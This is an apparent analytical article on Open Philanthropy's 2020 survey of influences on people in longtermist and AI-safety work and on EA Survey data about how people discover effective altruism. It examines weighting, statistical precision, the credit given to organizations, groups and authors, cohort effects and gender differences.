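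A's unweighted lead depends on the scale. If "helped a lot" were worth 8 points, B would lead by 9 to 8. The weighted lead is less sensitive to the scale, since A would stay just ahead, by 400 to 390, even if "helped a lot" were worth only 4 points. But that lead comes entirely from one person, and if she overestimates how much A helped her, nobody else's answer can correct the error. The choice also depends on the funder's goals. A funder who wanted to help many people a little would fund B, even if another funder chose A on the same evidence.

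### What a list does to the answers

People respond differently when they see a list. The clearest example is Open Philanthropy itself, which ranked first or second on the two measures based on the table of influences but 13th or 15th on the two based on unaided answers. Local and student groups showed the opposite pattern, ranking first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours when respondents answered unaided, but fourth or seventh when they used the table. All these rankings are weighted.

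Rose checked whether 50 individual respondents contradicted themselves. About ten of them (20%) had named an organization, writing or platform as a top factor, then chose a different one instead when asked for their top influences. If someone ranks a fellowship among their four most important factors, it should also be among their top three items on a list that includes it, unless all four factors are on that list.

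Open Philanthropy's version of the expectation is too strict. It suggests that a consistent respondent's top influences would all be among their top factors. But someone whose four factors were her mother, a teacher, her doctorate and 80,000 Hours would have to go beyond them to name three influences from the table, and she wouldn't be contradicting herself. The 20% figure still holds because Rose counted people who had ranked a new item above one they had already named.

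When respondents see a list of organizations and are asked whether each one helped them, they may instead answer an easier question, which is whether they like it. Open Philanthropy is therefore more suspicious of prompted answers by default. But a list can also remind people of things they had forgotten. Someone thinking about turning points may not recall a grant that paid her rent for a year, even though it made the rest of her work possible. Open Philanthropy had further reasons to doubt answers about itself, since respondents could be crediting it for things it funded, or being polite.

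Unaided answers are also open to suggestion. All the respondents knew who was running the survey and that it was largely about effective altruism, which may have made them think of a student group sooner than a high school debating club. Open Philanthropy doesn't know how large this effect was.

The open answers made it possible to check whether the list of 34 had a serious gap. Respondents did not often credit an organization or writer from this world that was missing from the list. The closest to a missed influence was the blog *Wait But Why*, which mattered to only a few people.

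### How precise the scores are

Open Philanthropy did no significance tests. Rose thought that averages, graphs and direct accounts were better suited to a dataset of at most 217 people. She also argued that something only five respondents credited would still be worth knowing about, because each respondent represented so much expected value. That makes sense for finding programs to look into. For a ranking, it also matters how easily the order could have come out differently by chance.

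Fewer than 16 people were enough to put an organization in third place by unweighted share of top-factor listings. An item listed by exactly 16 of the 217 respondents would have a figure of 7.4%. If the respondents were a random sample from a much larger population, the standard error of that figure would be √(0.074 × 0.926 ÷ 217), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, would run from 3.9% to 10.9%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small percentages, would run from 4.6% to 11.6%, and the top of both ranges is more than twice the bottom.

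The order of two items close together in the ranking is even less certain. Suppose 15 people list one item, 10 list another, and nobody lists both. If each of those 25 people had been equally likely to name either item, a gap of five or more would occur by chance about 42% of the time. Rose left out the top-factor results for individual local groups because the counts were so small.

These calculations treat the respondents as a small sample from a large population, but they may have been most of a small one. If only 300 people fitted the description and 217 of them responded, the margin of error around 7.4% shrinks from about 3.5 percentage points to 1.8. That margin accounts only for the people who didn't take part, not for the chance that the same respondents would answer differently on another day. Rose's check of 50 people suggests that some of them would.

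Weighting has the opposite effect, because it makes the results depend on fewer people. The square of the total weight, divided by the sum of the squared weights, is a standard approximation for how many equally weighted people would give the same precision. For the three invented respondents, that is 130² ÷ (100² + 20² + 10²), or about 1.6 people. If 207 of the survey's respondents had a weight of 50 and the other ten had 500, all 217 would give about the same precision as 78 equally weighted people. The real weights are private, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the survey, but its weighted scores must be less precise than they would be if all 217 people counted equally.

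Moss's point about the many ratings each person gave applies most directly to impact points. Each respondent could rate 34 influences, for up to 7,378 ratings in all. This helps because the same person's ratings of two influences can be compared. Someone who tends to rate generously raises both scores, so that tendency largely cancels out of the difference. If different people had rated each influence, one could score higher just because its raters were more generous.

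According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, asking 20 people two questions is as good as asking 40 people one question each if the answers to the two questions are unrelated. The gain from asking everyone both questions is larger if people who give a high answer to one tend to give a high answer to the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the ratings of A and B, 217 people who rated both would give as precise a comparison as 868 people who each rated only one. Respondents to the 2020 EA Survey also each rated several causes, and Rethink Priorities analyzed their ratings with a linear mixed model, which can allow for some people giving higher ratings than others overall.

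Open Philanthropy could have done the same with impact points, and those comparisons may well be more reliable than it realized. Moss's point helps much less with top factors, because each person gave only about four answers, spread over hundreds of possible things. Extra ratings also can't make up for the people the advisers never named.

### Whether the four measures deserve equal weight

Open Philanthropy sees no clear way to weigh the four measures' flaws against each other. It recommends giving each measure about equal weight, using the weighted versions, and treating the results with some suspicion because they depend on how the question is asked.

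Readers can follow this advice by averaging each item's rank on the four measures, though ranks don't show the size of the gaps between items. If they averaged the published percentages instead, the count of mentions would dominate, because an item might appear in the free text of 30% of respondents while no influence got more than 10% of the impact points.

The four measures also aren't independent. Top factors and mentions both come from the brainstorm, and anyone who named a program as a top factor had almost certainly mentioned it there. A respondent who forgot a program during the brainstorm would therefore leave it out of both measures. Impact points and top influences both come from the table. Weighting the four measures equally thus gives half the weight to what people remember unaided and half to what they choose from a list. That seems a reasonable place to start, since nobody knows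 which is more accurate.

The effect of weighting the four measures equally can be tested on Open Philanthropy and local groups, the two items whose ranks the list affected most. Open Philanthropy ranks 1, 2, 13 and 15, an average of 7.75. Local groups average 3.25, counting their tie for first as a first, so equal weights put them well ahead. Open Philanthropy would overtake them only if the two list-based measures had more than 76% of the weight. Giving prompted answers twice the weight of unprompted ones would still leave local groups ahead. Most other items moved less between the prompted and unprompted measures, but many have much closer averages, so a small change in the weights could reverse their order.

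## What the 2020 respondents credited: organizations, writings, individuals and groups

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, organizations, most of which worked on building the community, got between 60% and 70% of the credit that went to the 34 named influences, depending on how the answers were scored. Books, blogs and other writings got between 20% and 30%. "Discussion platforms", which covered student groups, local meetups and online forums, got between 10% and 20%.

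These figures leave out individuals. When Open Philanthropy added the mentors, friends and colleagues whom respondents had named, individuals received about 30% of the credit. The share for organizations fell to about 40%, for writings to 15% and for discussion platforms to 10%.

The two sets of figures are more consistent than they look. The second set includes individuals as a category, which lowers the other shares. With individuals excluded, organizations would have 40 of the remaining 65 points, or 62%, writings 23%, and discussion platforms 15%. All three shares fall within the earlier ranges.

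The second set is less secure, though, because it comes from only one measure, the four top factors that respondents named without a list. The table of 34 influences contained no individuals, so nobody could rate a mentor there. The wording of the brainstorm may also have favored individuals. One of its four questions asked which people had mattered, and explained that the funder was particularly interested in those the respondent had dealt with directly. No question asked the same about organizations. Someone who had just written down five names was probably more likely to put one of them among her top four. (The table of influences steered people toward organizations in much the same way, so the first set of figures has its own version of this problem.)

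Individuals got this credit for personal contact, while credit for Yudkowsky's essays, for example, went to writings. Rose reports that some individuals who, for example, gave advice or introduced people to each other scored about as well as whole organizations or the entire works of significant authors. Rose cautions that this conclusion, too, rests on one measure.

Credit for an organization is often hard to separate from credit for a person. Suppose a student meets an alignment researcher at an EA Global conference and later becomes his intern. She could list the researcher, CEA (which ran the conference), or "the EA community". Open Philanthropy would have put each answer in a different category.

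### Half the top factors had no clear link to effective altruism

The 34 influences and the named individuals together account for only about 38% of the 867 top-factor listings. About another 11% were clearly about effective altruism or related ideas but too vague to assign, such as "conversations with EAs". The rest, about half of all listings, had no clear connection to these influences or ideas. In these, respondents named factors such as a supportive family, an open mind or a generally altruistic outlook, and Open Philanthropy's examples include "my mom".

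If an average respondent's four top factors matched these proportions, two would be unrelated to effective altruism, one would be a named influence, and the fourth would be about equally likely to be a particular person or something vague like "the EA community".

The exact share of listings that belongs to effective altruism is uncertain because some of the people respondents named were probably outside the movement. Open Philanthropy guesses that these outsiders account for at most 5 of the 12 percentage points that went to individuals, and estimates that 45–50% of listings were clearly related to effective altruism and neighboring communities.

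Some of the other answers don't easily fit the question, which asked respondents to compare themselves with peers such as siblings or classmates. For example, a supportive mother has usually supported the respondent's siblings too, so she probably wouldn't explain a difference from them, though she could explain a difference from classmates.

These figures don't show that programs matter little. A respondent may have needed both an altruistic temperament and a student group to enter the field. If she lists both, each gets one listing, although neither would have been enough alone. The figures are consistent with programs mostly influencing people who were already unusual in some way, which is roughly what one would expect of people who attend meetings about the long-run future.

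Organizations and groups might have received more credit if some answers had been less vague. Some of the "conversations with EAs," for example, surely happened at conferences or student groups on the funder's list. If half of the vague answers belonged to named influences, the share of the 34 would rise from about 26% of all listings to about 31%.

### The influences that did best

Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, in tables posted as images. It worried that a full ranking would give readers a worse impression of low-scoring organizations than the evidence justified, partly because an organization's score depended heavily on when its programs had been active. It also sorted the best performers into two tiers, without ranking the items within each tier.

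According to Rose, these influences did well across many of the measures:

- 80,000 Hours, CEA and FHI;
- local and university EA groups;
- the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer.

OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong make up the lower tier. Each did as well as the items above on some measures, or some versions of them, but much worse on others. CFAR, for example, came fourth by unweighted share of top-factor listings, just behind CEA and ahead of FHI. If Open Philanthropy had published only that measure, CFAR would have looked like one of the most important organizations in the field.

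CEA ranked high mainly because of conferences. Most of its impact points came from EA Global and the EAGx conferences, which are similar events that local organizers run in other cities. CEA also supports student groups, but respondents who benefited from a group would usually have credited the group instead.

Respondents credited CFAR for its main workshops and for two programs connected with MIRI: a series of workshops on AI risk for computer scientists and a summer program for people interested in AI safety. These two programs are more directly about AI than CFAR's workshops on clearer thinking, so a funder can't tell from the combined score which kind of event to pay for.

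LessWrong appeared in the table twice, because a new team took over the site in about 2017 and the funder wanted to compare the two periods. Its place in the lower tier reflects both periods together. The survey also asked respondents to credit Yudkowsky's essays separately, although many had read them on LessWrong. A single item covering the site and everything on it would presumably have scored much higher.

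The three authors ranked about as high as some organizations, or higher. Singer's presence is the most surprising, since his best-known argument is about poverty and the survey was aimed at people with longtermist plans. Some respondents probably came to AI through that argument, first accepting that they should do a great deal of good and later asking which problem to work on. But Open Philanthropy's ranking combines all respondents, so it doesn't show whether Singer mattered as much to those in AI as to the others.

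Open Philanthropy didn't adjust these results for size or cost. It counted credit the same way for an organization with dozens of staff as for an essay from 1972, even though only the organization needs funding.

The 2020 EA Survey gives a partial check on Open Philanthropy's results. Its respondents most often chose personal contact with effective altruists, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups as the biggest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, according to Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy's respondents also credited all of these heavily except GiveWell. Many of the charities GiveWell evaluates work on global health, so it makes sense that it did better in a survey of the whole movement than among people with longtermist plans. Both surveys reached people mainly through the movement's own networks, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

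### OpenAI's high weighted scores

OpenAI is the clearest example of an influence whose rank depends on how respondents are weighted. It ranked near the top for both impact points and top-influence listings when responses were weighted, but substantially lower when all respondents counted equally, because highly weighted OpenAI employees credited their employer.

A few heavily weighted respondents could produce a high score. Suppose that most respondents have a weight of 50 and three OpenAI employees have a weight of 500. If all three say that OpenAI "helped a lot" (10 points), it gets 3 × 500 × 10 = 15,000 weighted points. A podcast would need 100 ordinary respondents to say that it "helped" (3 points) to get the same total (100 × 50 × 3). Without weights, OpenAI would have 30 points and the podcast 300. Because the real weights are private, readers can't tell how many people contributed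 to OpenAI's actual score.

FHI was also an employer, but it came fifth by unweighted share of top-factor listings, so its high ranking doesn't depend on the weights in the same way.

Respondents could reasonably credit an employer in a survey about expected impact, since a job can teach a researcher more than a workshop can and give her computing power and colleagues she couldn't find elsewhere. But people usually take such a job after deciding to work on AI safety. If 80,000 Hours persuaded a physicist to enter the field and OpenAI then hired him, he could truthfully say that the job did more for his impact than the advice did. OpenAI's score is therefore weaker evidence of how people enter AI safety than the scores of organizations that recruit or advise people.

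Open Philanthropy adds that in some cases the credit may belong to individuals or small teams inside OpenAI rather than to the company. Respondents answered between September and November 2020, before a group of employees left OpenAI and Anthropic was founded. Respondents who had been helped by those employees might have given quite different answers a year later.

### How widely the credit was spread

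All 34 influences received impact points, and none received more than 10% of the total. The highest-scoring influences received about 40 times as many points as the lowest-scoring ones, less than the 100-fold differences that Open Philanthropy had thought plausible.

An equal split among all 34 would have given each about 3% of the points. The highest share was at most about three and a half times that. The 40-fold gap arises mostly because the lowest scorers got so little, no more than about a quarter of a percent each.

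These low scores may not mean much. Open Philanthropy admits it should probably have left a few items off the list, because they turned out to matter to few respondents. Leaving them off would have narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest scores without changing how much any item had helped. On the other hand, the list consisted of things that informed people expected to be important. The many projects that nobody thought to include might have scored even lower, which would make the gap across all of field-building larger than 40-fold.

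The spread also depends on how the items were divided. 80,000 Hours was one item, though it has a website, a podcast and an advice service, and splitting it into those parts would have lowered the top score. All the world's local EA groups were also one item. LessWrong was two items, and merging them would have raised its score.

The survey also asked respondents what advice they would give to a funder who wanted to attract people very similar to themselves. Open Philanthropy found the 126 answers very diverse, with no single program that everyone was asking for. None of the four measures use these answers, which also suggest that credit was widely spread. That makes it less likely that the flatness is only a product of the rating scale, which couldn't record very large differences. There could still be large differences in actual effect, since people can disagree about what would work and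 some of them can be wrong.

No one organization could replace the others, since a grantmaker who had funded only the top scorer would have missed at least 90% of the impact points. But even a tenfold gap between two programs would still be a good reason to prefer the higher-scoring one, if they cost the same and the gap was real.

### Local and university groups

Discussion platforms received the smallest share of the credit, even though they included local EA groups. When respondents listed their top factors unaided, they named local EA groups far more often than any other of the 34 influences, according to Open Philanthropy. Organizations scored higher as a category because their total combines the scores of many organizations.

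Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a local group. They mentioned 66 groups, and in ten cases Open Philanthropy couldn't identify the group. Most were university or city groups, such as Yale EA and EA London, and a few were for a particular topic, such as an AI safety reading group. The analysis left out rationalist meetups, which were a separate item in the table of influences.

University groups got most of the points, and a handful of famous universities got most of those.

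| Groups | Share of all groups' points, unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The bottom two rows imply that points were very unevenly distributed even among elite universities. Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard averaged 11% of the unweighted points each. The other eleven universities in the top 15 shared 12%, or about 1% each. Weighting the points increases the difference from about 10-fold to about 18-fold.

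Berkeley wasn't among the top 15, and adding it would raise that row's weighted share from 61% to 65%. Its groups alone therefore had about half as many weighted points as the groups at those eleven universities combined. Being in the top 15 evidently doesn't determine how well a university's groups do.

Rose suggests that groups at places like Princeton and MIT might have been able to do much more if they had matched the leading four. There are at least three other possible explanations for the gap.

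#### The age of the group

Some groups at top universities started only in 2016 or later, while those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard were much older. Most of the effects the survey picked up seem to date from 2015 to 2018, so a group that opened in September 2016 would have been active for a little over half of that period.

If it had been as productive per year as an older group, it would have scored a little over half as much, and the observed gap is much larger than that. But this estimate is too high for new groups, because they often start with a few members and an organizer who is learning the job. Their members then need several years to come to the attention of Open Philanthropy's advisers, so a group that began in 2018 would hardly show up at all. Age could therefore explain a good part of the gap, particularly if several of the eleven universities had no active group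 for most of the period.

The weights tended to be higher for people who had done longtermist work for longer, and the oldest groups presumably had more of these people among their former members. The leading four groups' rise from 44% to 53% may therefore reflect when their members joined, rather than any special ability to attract promising people.

#### The university's students

A group has an easier job at a university with many ambitious, technically skilled students, some of whom would have entered the field anyway. Rose estimates that MIT undergraduates were about twice as likely as those at Oxford or Cambridge to end up as respondents. The rate at Yale was similar to MIT's, and the rates at Harvard and Stanford were similar to those at Oxford and Cambridge.

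MIT and Yale supplied more respondents for their size than the four universities whose groups got most of the credit. If groups were the main reason some universities produce more people for this work than others, we would expect the opposite. The numbers are small, since only about 15 respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, and the advisers may simply have known more people from there. Still, the points given to a group at Oxford may not measure how many people it added to the field.

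These results don't refute Rose's suggestion about MIT either. If so many MIT students were entering the field with little help from a group, a strong group might have brought in even more, or it might have reached only people who would have entered anyway. The survey can't show which is true.

Oxford also had the advantage of being home to FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, which does academic research on which problems matter most. Rose thinks these two institutes probably explain part of Oxford's popularity for graduate study among respondents. Some people presumably moved there because they already wanted to do this sort of work and then joined the local group, which may well have helped them but didn't bring them into the field.

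#### Organizers who credit their own group

A fair number of respondents had founded or organized the group they credited. Some said this role was part of how the group had affected them, for instance because running it drew them further into the ideas.

This is a real benefit, and a funder might reasonably pay for it. But most people think of a student group as benefiting someone who comes to a talk, gets interested and changes her plans. Three organizers who each say their group "helped a lot" give it 30 points, as many as ten ordinary members who say it "helped". A group could therefore score well without changing the plans of anyone who only attended.

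Organizers were also more likely than ordinary members to be in the survey, because Open Philanthropy looked for people who knew the community well, and people who help lead a group usually do. It doesn't report how many of the points came from organizers. Anyone with access to the answers could easily score each group again without the organizers' answers to see how much they affect the results.

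Even with that correction, the points wouldn't measure a group's success rate. Open Philanthropy notes that its respondents were probably a small fraction of each group's members. A group with 50 members and a group with 1,000 would look the same in the table if each had helped 10 respondents.

### Negative reactions to rationalist influences

The survey strongly encouraged criticism. Its instructions said that even weak impressions were useful, and that respondents shouldn't demand better evidence for a complaint than for praise. The questions covered how much each influence had helped or hindered respondents, and how they felt about it on a scale from very negative to very positive.

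Open Philanthropy then took the respondents who felt positively or negatively about each influence and calculated the share who felt positively. Many influences scored 100%, and most of the others scored close to that. But the ten influences that Open Philanthropy classed as rationalist, or close to it, got negative responses more often on average than the others. The pattern was similar but weaker for the share of reported effects that were positive, because respondents disliked influences more often than they said those influences had held them back.

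Some rationalist organizations and writings scored highly, though, and the lowest score, 17%, went to an influence that Open Philanthropy hadn't classed as rationalist. One of the low rationalist scores may be due to chance, because few people expressed any feeling about the item.

In the results on net credit, Yudkowsky's writings did well on many measures, and CFAR and LessWrong did well on some, so the share of positive reactions doesn't show that rationalist organizations and writings did less good. That share doesn't depend on how many people an influence reached or how much it helped them. Suppose 60 people attend a workshop, and ten say it helped a lot, 30 say it helped, and 20 say it slightly hindered them. The workshop has a net score of 100 + 90 − 20 = 170 impact points, although only two-thirds of its effects were positive. A newsletter that slightly helped 20 people and hindered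 nobody would score 20 points, although all of its effects were positive.

The calculation also ignores neutral answers, because Open Philanthropy suspected that some people had ticked "neutral" for things they barely knew, as the question about feelings had no option for saying so. A high score therefore shows mainly that an influence has few critics, since one that a tenth of respondents love and the rest feel neutral about gets the same score as one that everybody loves.

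Open Philanthropy doesn't explain why rationalist influences drew more criticism. It reports that respondents weren't unhappy in general, rating their satisfaction with the effective altruism community, excluding its rationalist neighbors, at about 7.5 out of 10 on average. People who came through effective altruism may have judged the neighboring community more harshly than their own, or some rationalist programs may have demanded more of participants and so left fewer of them indifferent. The published results don't favor either explanation.

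The harm could be larger than these answers suggest. Rose points out that the survey mostly collects success stories, so people who were partly put off may have answered it, but people who were put off entirely could not. For example, a programmer who hated one workshop and went back to writing software for banks would never have received the survey email. This gap affects every influence on the list, and it makes net credit too favorable for those that drove the most people away.

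## How people first hear of the ideas, and what draws them in

The EA Survey has run since 2014, so it can show which routes into effective altruism have become more or less common. Those routes also lead people to causes other than AI safety.

### One answer or several

The EA Survey lets respondents name only one way they first heard of effective altruism, so the percentages for that question add up to 100%. Respondents can choose several factors that were important for getting them involved, and in the 2024 edition they chose 3.73 on average, which brings the total to about 370%. Almost every source therefore gets a higher percentage for involvement than for first contact. In 2019, according to Rethink Priorities, only 2.5% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from Giving What We Can, but 25.2% said it was important for getting them involved. For the EA Global conferences,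 the figures were 0.2% and around 10%.

Dividing each involvement figure by the average number of ticks per respondent gives a rough correction. In 2024, 15.8% of respondents first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours, and 59.2% said it was important for getting involved. Dividing 59.2% by 3.73 gives 15.9%, so 80,000 Hours received about 16% of all ticks, nearly the same as its share of first contacts. Personal contact falls from 17.9% of first contacts to about 12% of ticks. Giving What We Can still rises after the correction, from 2.5% to about 7% in the 2019 figures, so it does seem to matter more once people know of the movement.

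The correction treats all ticks as equal, and they probably aren't. A person who ticks eight boxes may care about only one of them.

### What changed between 2014 and 2024

The 2024 edition is the latest. Moss's list of posts on the EA Forum includes results from it published during 2025, and none from a newer edition.

The table below gives the share of respondents who named each source as their first contact. A dash means the edition didn't have that option or its report shows the figure only in a chart. Figures marked "about" are approximate, and some are estimated from subgroup results or from the reported change since the previous edition.

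| First contact | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 14.6% | 16% | 14% | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 5.0% | 8% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| LessWrong | 31.4% | 12% | 9.6% | about 8% | – | about 7% |
| Books, articles and blogs | – | – | about 11% | 9% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Podcasts | – | – | 5.6% | about 7% | – | about 7% |
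| EA groups | – | 5% | 5.2% | 7–8% | – | about 8% |

The categories changed slightly between editions. In 2014 the closest option to "personal contact" was "friend", and in 2019 books and articles were separate categories.

The next table gives the share of respondents who called each factor important for getting involved. The 2014 percentages are Hurford and colleagues' counts divided by all 813 respondents.

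| Important for involvement | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 29% | – | 34.8% | 35.4% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| 80,000 Hours | 18% | – | 47.8% | 50.7% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| LessWrong | 39% | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Books | – | – | – | – | – | about 28% |
| Podcasts | – | – | – | – | – | about 20% |
| EA groups | 12% | – | 23.5% | – | 36.8% | 30.6% |

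(The 2019 and 2020 reports each give two slightly different involvement figures for 80,000 Hours, one in the summary and one in the main text. The table uses the summaries. The main text has 46.6% and 50.1%.)

The share of people naming 80,000 Hours rose in every edition on both questions. The rise between 2020 and 2022 may be smaller than it looks, because people ticked more boxes in 2022, an average of 3.7 factors compared with 3.3 in 2020. The organization's share of all ticks barely changed, from about 15.4% to 15.7%. Extra ticks don't explain the rise between 2019 and 2020, when people ticked fewer boxes but the organization's share of ticks still rose from about 13% to 15%.

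LessWrong fell furthest, partly because of who took the 2014 survey, which the organizers had shared on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell or 80,000 Hours. But *EA Survey 2018*, by Rethink Priorities, also counted respondents by the year they had heard of effective altruism. It found that LessWrong and Giving What We Can had been recruiting fewer people since 2015, while most other sources were recruiting more.

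Without such counts, a falling percentage is hard to interpret. In the same data, the number of respondents who heard of effective altruism in a given year rose from a little over 200 in 2009–2012 to 700 in 2017. A website that brought in 50 people in both periods would have seen its share drop from nearly 25% to 7% without becoming less effective.

*EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) lists Giving What We Can among the sources that were declining. A further reason for this, according to a commenter, is that its local chapters turned into EA groups around 2017, so a student who would once have credited Giving What We Can would now credit an EA group.

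Some apparent growth may also come from how people reached the survey. The share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism from Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024, but the blog was also one of the largest sources of links to the 2024 survey. Excluding everyone who followed its link lowers the 2024 figure to 4.6%, which would remove nearly all of the increase. This test overcorrects, as it did for 80,000 Hours in 2020, but it does show that the share could nearly double in the survey without recruitment doubling. The same test lowers 80,000 Hours' share of first contacts in 2024 from 15.8% to 11.5%.

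### Comparing survey years and comparing entry cohorts

Each column in the tables combines everyone who answered that year's survey, whether they joined last month or ten years ago. A new route into the movement shows up slowly because the figures also include people who joined earlier. In 2024, 15.8% of all respondents had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours, compared with 24.6% of the most recent entrants.

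The second figure comes from grouping a single edition's respondents into cohorts by the year they got involved. This picks up new routes sooner. But the older cohorts include only people who stayed in the movement and were still willing to answer a survey about it. If people from one source leave faster than people from another, the older cohorts will misrepresent how people used to join.

Suppose podcasts and friends each brought in 100 people in 2016 and another 100 in 2020. By the 2020 survey, 30 of the people who came through podcasts in 2016 and 60 of those who came through friends that year are still in the field. Podcasts then account for 33% of the 2016 cohort and 50% of the 2020 cohort, so they appear to have become much more important even though they brought in the same number of people both years.

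Something similar seems to have happened with real podcasts. Rethink Priorities reports that 15.2% of the people who got involved in effective altruism in 2020 had first heard of it from a podcast, compared with 3% of respondents who had joined before 2017. In their written comments, 59% of the podcast recruits named Sam Harris, a writer whose podcast has a very large audience. Harris had interviewed William MacAskill, a philosopher and the author of *Doing Good Better*, a book about effective altruism, in 2016 and again in 2020. Harris also publicly pledged in 2020 to give away part of his income.

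In the discussion of the Rethink Priorities report, a reader asked whether the 2016 interview might once have brought in just as many people. Moss responded by comparing the same cohorts in the 2019 and 2020 surveys. In the 2019 survey, podcasts were more common among people who joined around 2016. By the 2020 survey, the podcast share of the 2014–2017 cohorts had shrunk, while the share recruited by personal contacts had stayed steadier. People who came through podcasts had apparently been dropping out faster, or had at least stopped taking the survey.

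So part of the jump from 3% to 15.2% reflects earlier podcast recruits leaving. Moss's charts still show a large spike in 2020, but we don't know how much of it would remain if all those recruits had stayed. The year-by-year figures don't resolve this either, because the survey first offered "podcast" as an answer in 2019, after many people had written it in under "Other" in 2018.

The 2018 survey found that 25% of that year's entrants had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours. A year later, Rethink Priorities put the figure for the 2018 entrants at 17%. Recruits from 80,000 Hours may have left sooner than others. Alternatively, the 2018 survey may have reached an unusual group of newcomers because it ran partway through the year, or different websites may have shared the link. A figure for the newest cohort can change by about a third within a year, so it is a poor basis for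 a funding decision.

Comparing the same cohort across editions is the best of these methods, but it still relies on percentages. When the number of people from one source falls, the other sources' shares rise even if they brought in no one new. The earliest cohorts are also so small that their figures fluctuate a lot.

Cohorts are also harder to compare on what got people involved, because newcomers have had less time to encounter the listed factors and so tick fewer boxes. The two latest editions therefore give each factor's share of all the ticks in a cohort. From the older cohorts to the newer ones in 2024, the share for 80,000 Hours rose from around 10% to around 15%, while GiveWell's fell from around 15% to 5.3%.

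### First contact among Open Philanthropy's respondents

Rose gave each of the 217 respondents' accounts of their first contact up to three tags. About 15% of respondents received more than one, because they couldn't remember which source came first or had met several independently at about the same time. Thirteen respondents (6%) had come across two connected sources separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later learned of the connection. The real number is probably higher, since the survey didn't ask about this.

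These respondents first heard of the ideas at a median age of 20 and an average age of about 21, and 27% were 18 or younger. Weighting people by the expected value of their careers made little difference to these figures.

As in the EA Survey, personal contact was the most common route. Of the 217 first contacts, 79 (36%) involved someone the respondent knew. No individual had introduced more than two respondents, so these first contacts came through many different people.

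Only about 2% of Open Philanthropy's respondents first heard of the ideas through a podcast, close to the 3% among EA Survey respondents who got involved before 2017. The figure for the 2020 EA Survey as a whole was about 7%, but the pre-2017 group is the fairer comparison because most of Open Philanthropy's respondents had joined well before the surge in 2020.

About 4% of Open Philanthropy's respondents first heard of the ideas in a class, compared with 2% in the EA Survey. Nearly all of these were university philosophy classes, and two of the respondents heard of the ideas in Peter Singer's class at Princeton. Moss calculated 95% intervals of 2.1% to 7.7% for Open Philanthropy's figure and 1.3% to 2.5% for the EA Survey's. These overlap only slightly, so the difference may well be real. But 4% of 217 respondents is about nine people, only about five more than a 2% rate would have produced,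 which is little basis for funding philosophy lectures. Rose also noticed the gap in a long list of sources, and with so many comparisons, one is likely to stand out by chance.

### When a friend recommends a book

Both surveys need a way to classify someone who got a book from a friend. Rose tagged the friend only if the friend was central to the experience. If a friend casually mentioned Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and the respondent loved it and went on to spend months on LessWrong, Rose tagged the novel. Rose would tag the friend instead if the two had spent long evenings arguing about ethics.

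Under the narrower rule, about 26% of respondents first heard of the ideas from a personal contact, compared with 36% whose first exposure involved another person in any way.

Rose thought the rule reflected how replaceable each part of the story was, since anyone could have recommended the novel but no other book would have had the same effect. That is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and Rose concedes that the distinction may be "ill-advised and inconsistent." A respondent with only one friend who read that kind of fiction might never have heard of the novel without that friend, and a different book might have worked just as well on someone who was already looking for one.

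Respondents to the EA Survey decide for themselves, each by their own rule, which source to count as their first contact. Of the 92 people in 2019 who explained how they had come across 80,000 Hours, 17% said that a personal contact had pointed them to it, and another 23% had been searching for something like careers that do the most good. If those 92 were typical, personal contacts led to about 1.6 of the 9.6 percentage points recorded for 80,000 Hours. Some of the people who chose "personal contact" also said that the contact had sent them to a website. Personal contacts and websites were therefore each probably involved more often than the table of first contacts shows.

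The answer "LessWrong" also covers several different routes. Among the 58 people who explained that answer in 2019, 24% mentioned the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, 14% an event and 14% a local group. Someone who met rationalists at a meetup could therefore be counted with someone who read an essay alone.

Coders also classified 1,196 written answers from 2024 by whether anyone had been trying to reach the respondent. They found active outreach, such as an advertisement or a group's stall, in 31.2% of the answers. Another 24% involved passive outreach, as when someone searched for career advice and found a page written by effective altruists. The remaining 44.8% of respondents had heard in some other way, often from a friend or a news story.

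The coders counted hearing about the ideas from a friend as ordinary social life, but that friend may have joined because of a funded student group. The 44.8% figure therefore doesn't show that those people would have entered the field without funded outreach.

### Men and women arrive by different routes

Women are more likely than men to have first heard of effective altruism from someone they know. In 2022, Sleegers and Moss found that 30.2% of respondents who didn't describe themselves as men had first heard of it from a personal contact, compared with 18.4% of men. In 2024, the figures were about 25% for women and 15.2% for men. Women were also more likely to have first heard of it through 80,000 Hours (19.5% compared with 14.3%) and groups (11.4% compared with 7.2%). Men were more likely to have heard of it through Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and podcasts.

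The pattern is similar for what helped people get involved. In 2024, 52.2% of women and 43.3% of men called personal contact important, while 11.3% of women and 23.7% of men said the same of LessWrong.

Much of this probably reflects who was already in the audience. In 2019, women made up 15% of the people who had first heard of effective altruism from LessWrong, close to the 16% of users in LessWrong's own 2016 survey. Only 11% of podcast recruits were women. Most of these recruits came through Harris, who had said that 16% of his Twitter followers were women. These sources seem to have recruited men and women roughly in proportion to their audiences.

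Even when Rethink Priorities excluded everyone who had come through LessWrong, Scott Alexander's blog or a podcast, women made up only 31% of the remaining respondents. Most other routes also brought in more men than women, even personal contact, where women were 43%.

### What highly engaged people credit

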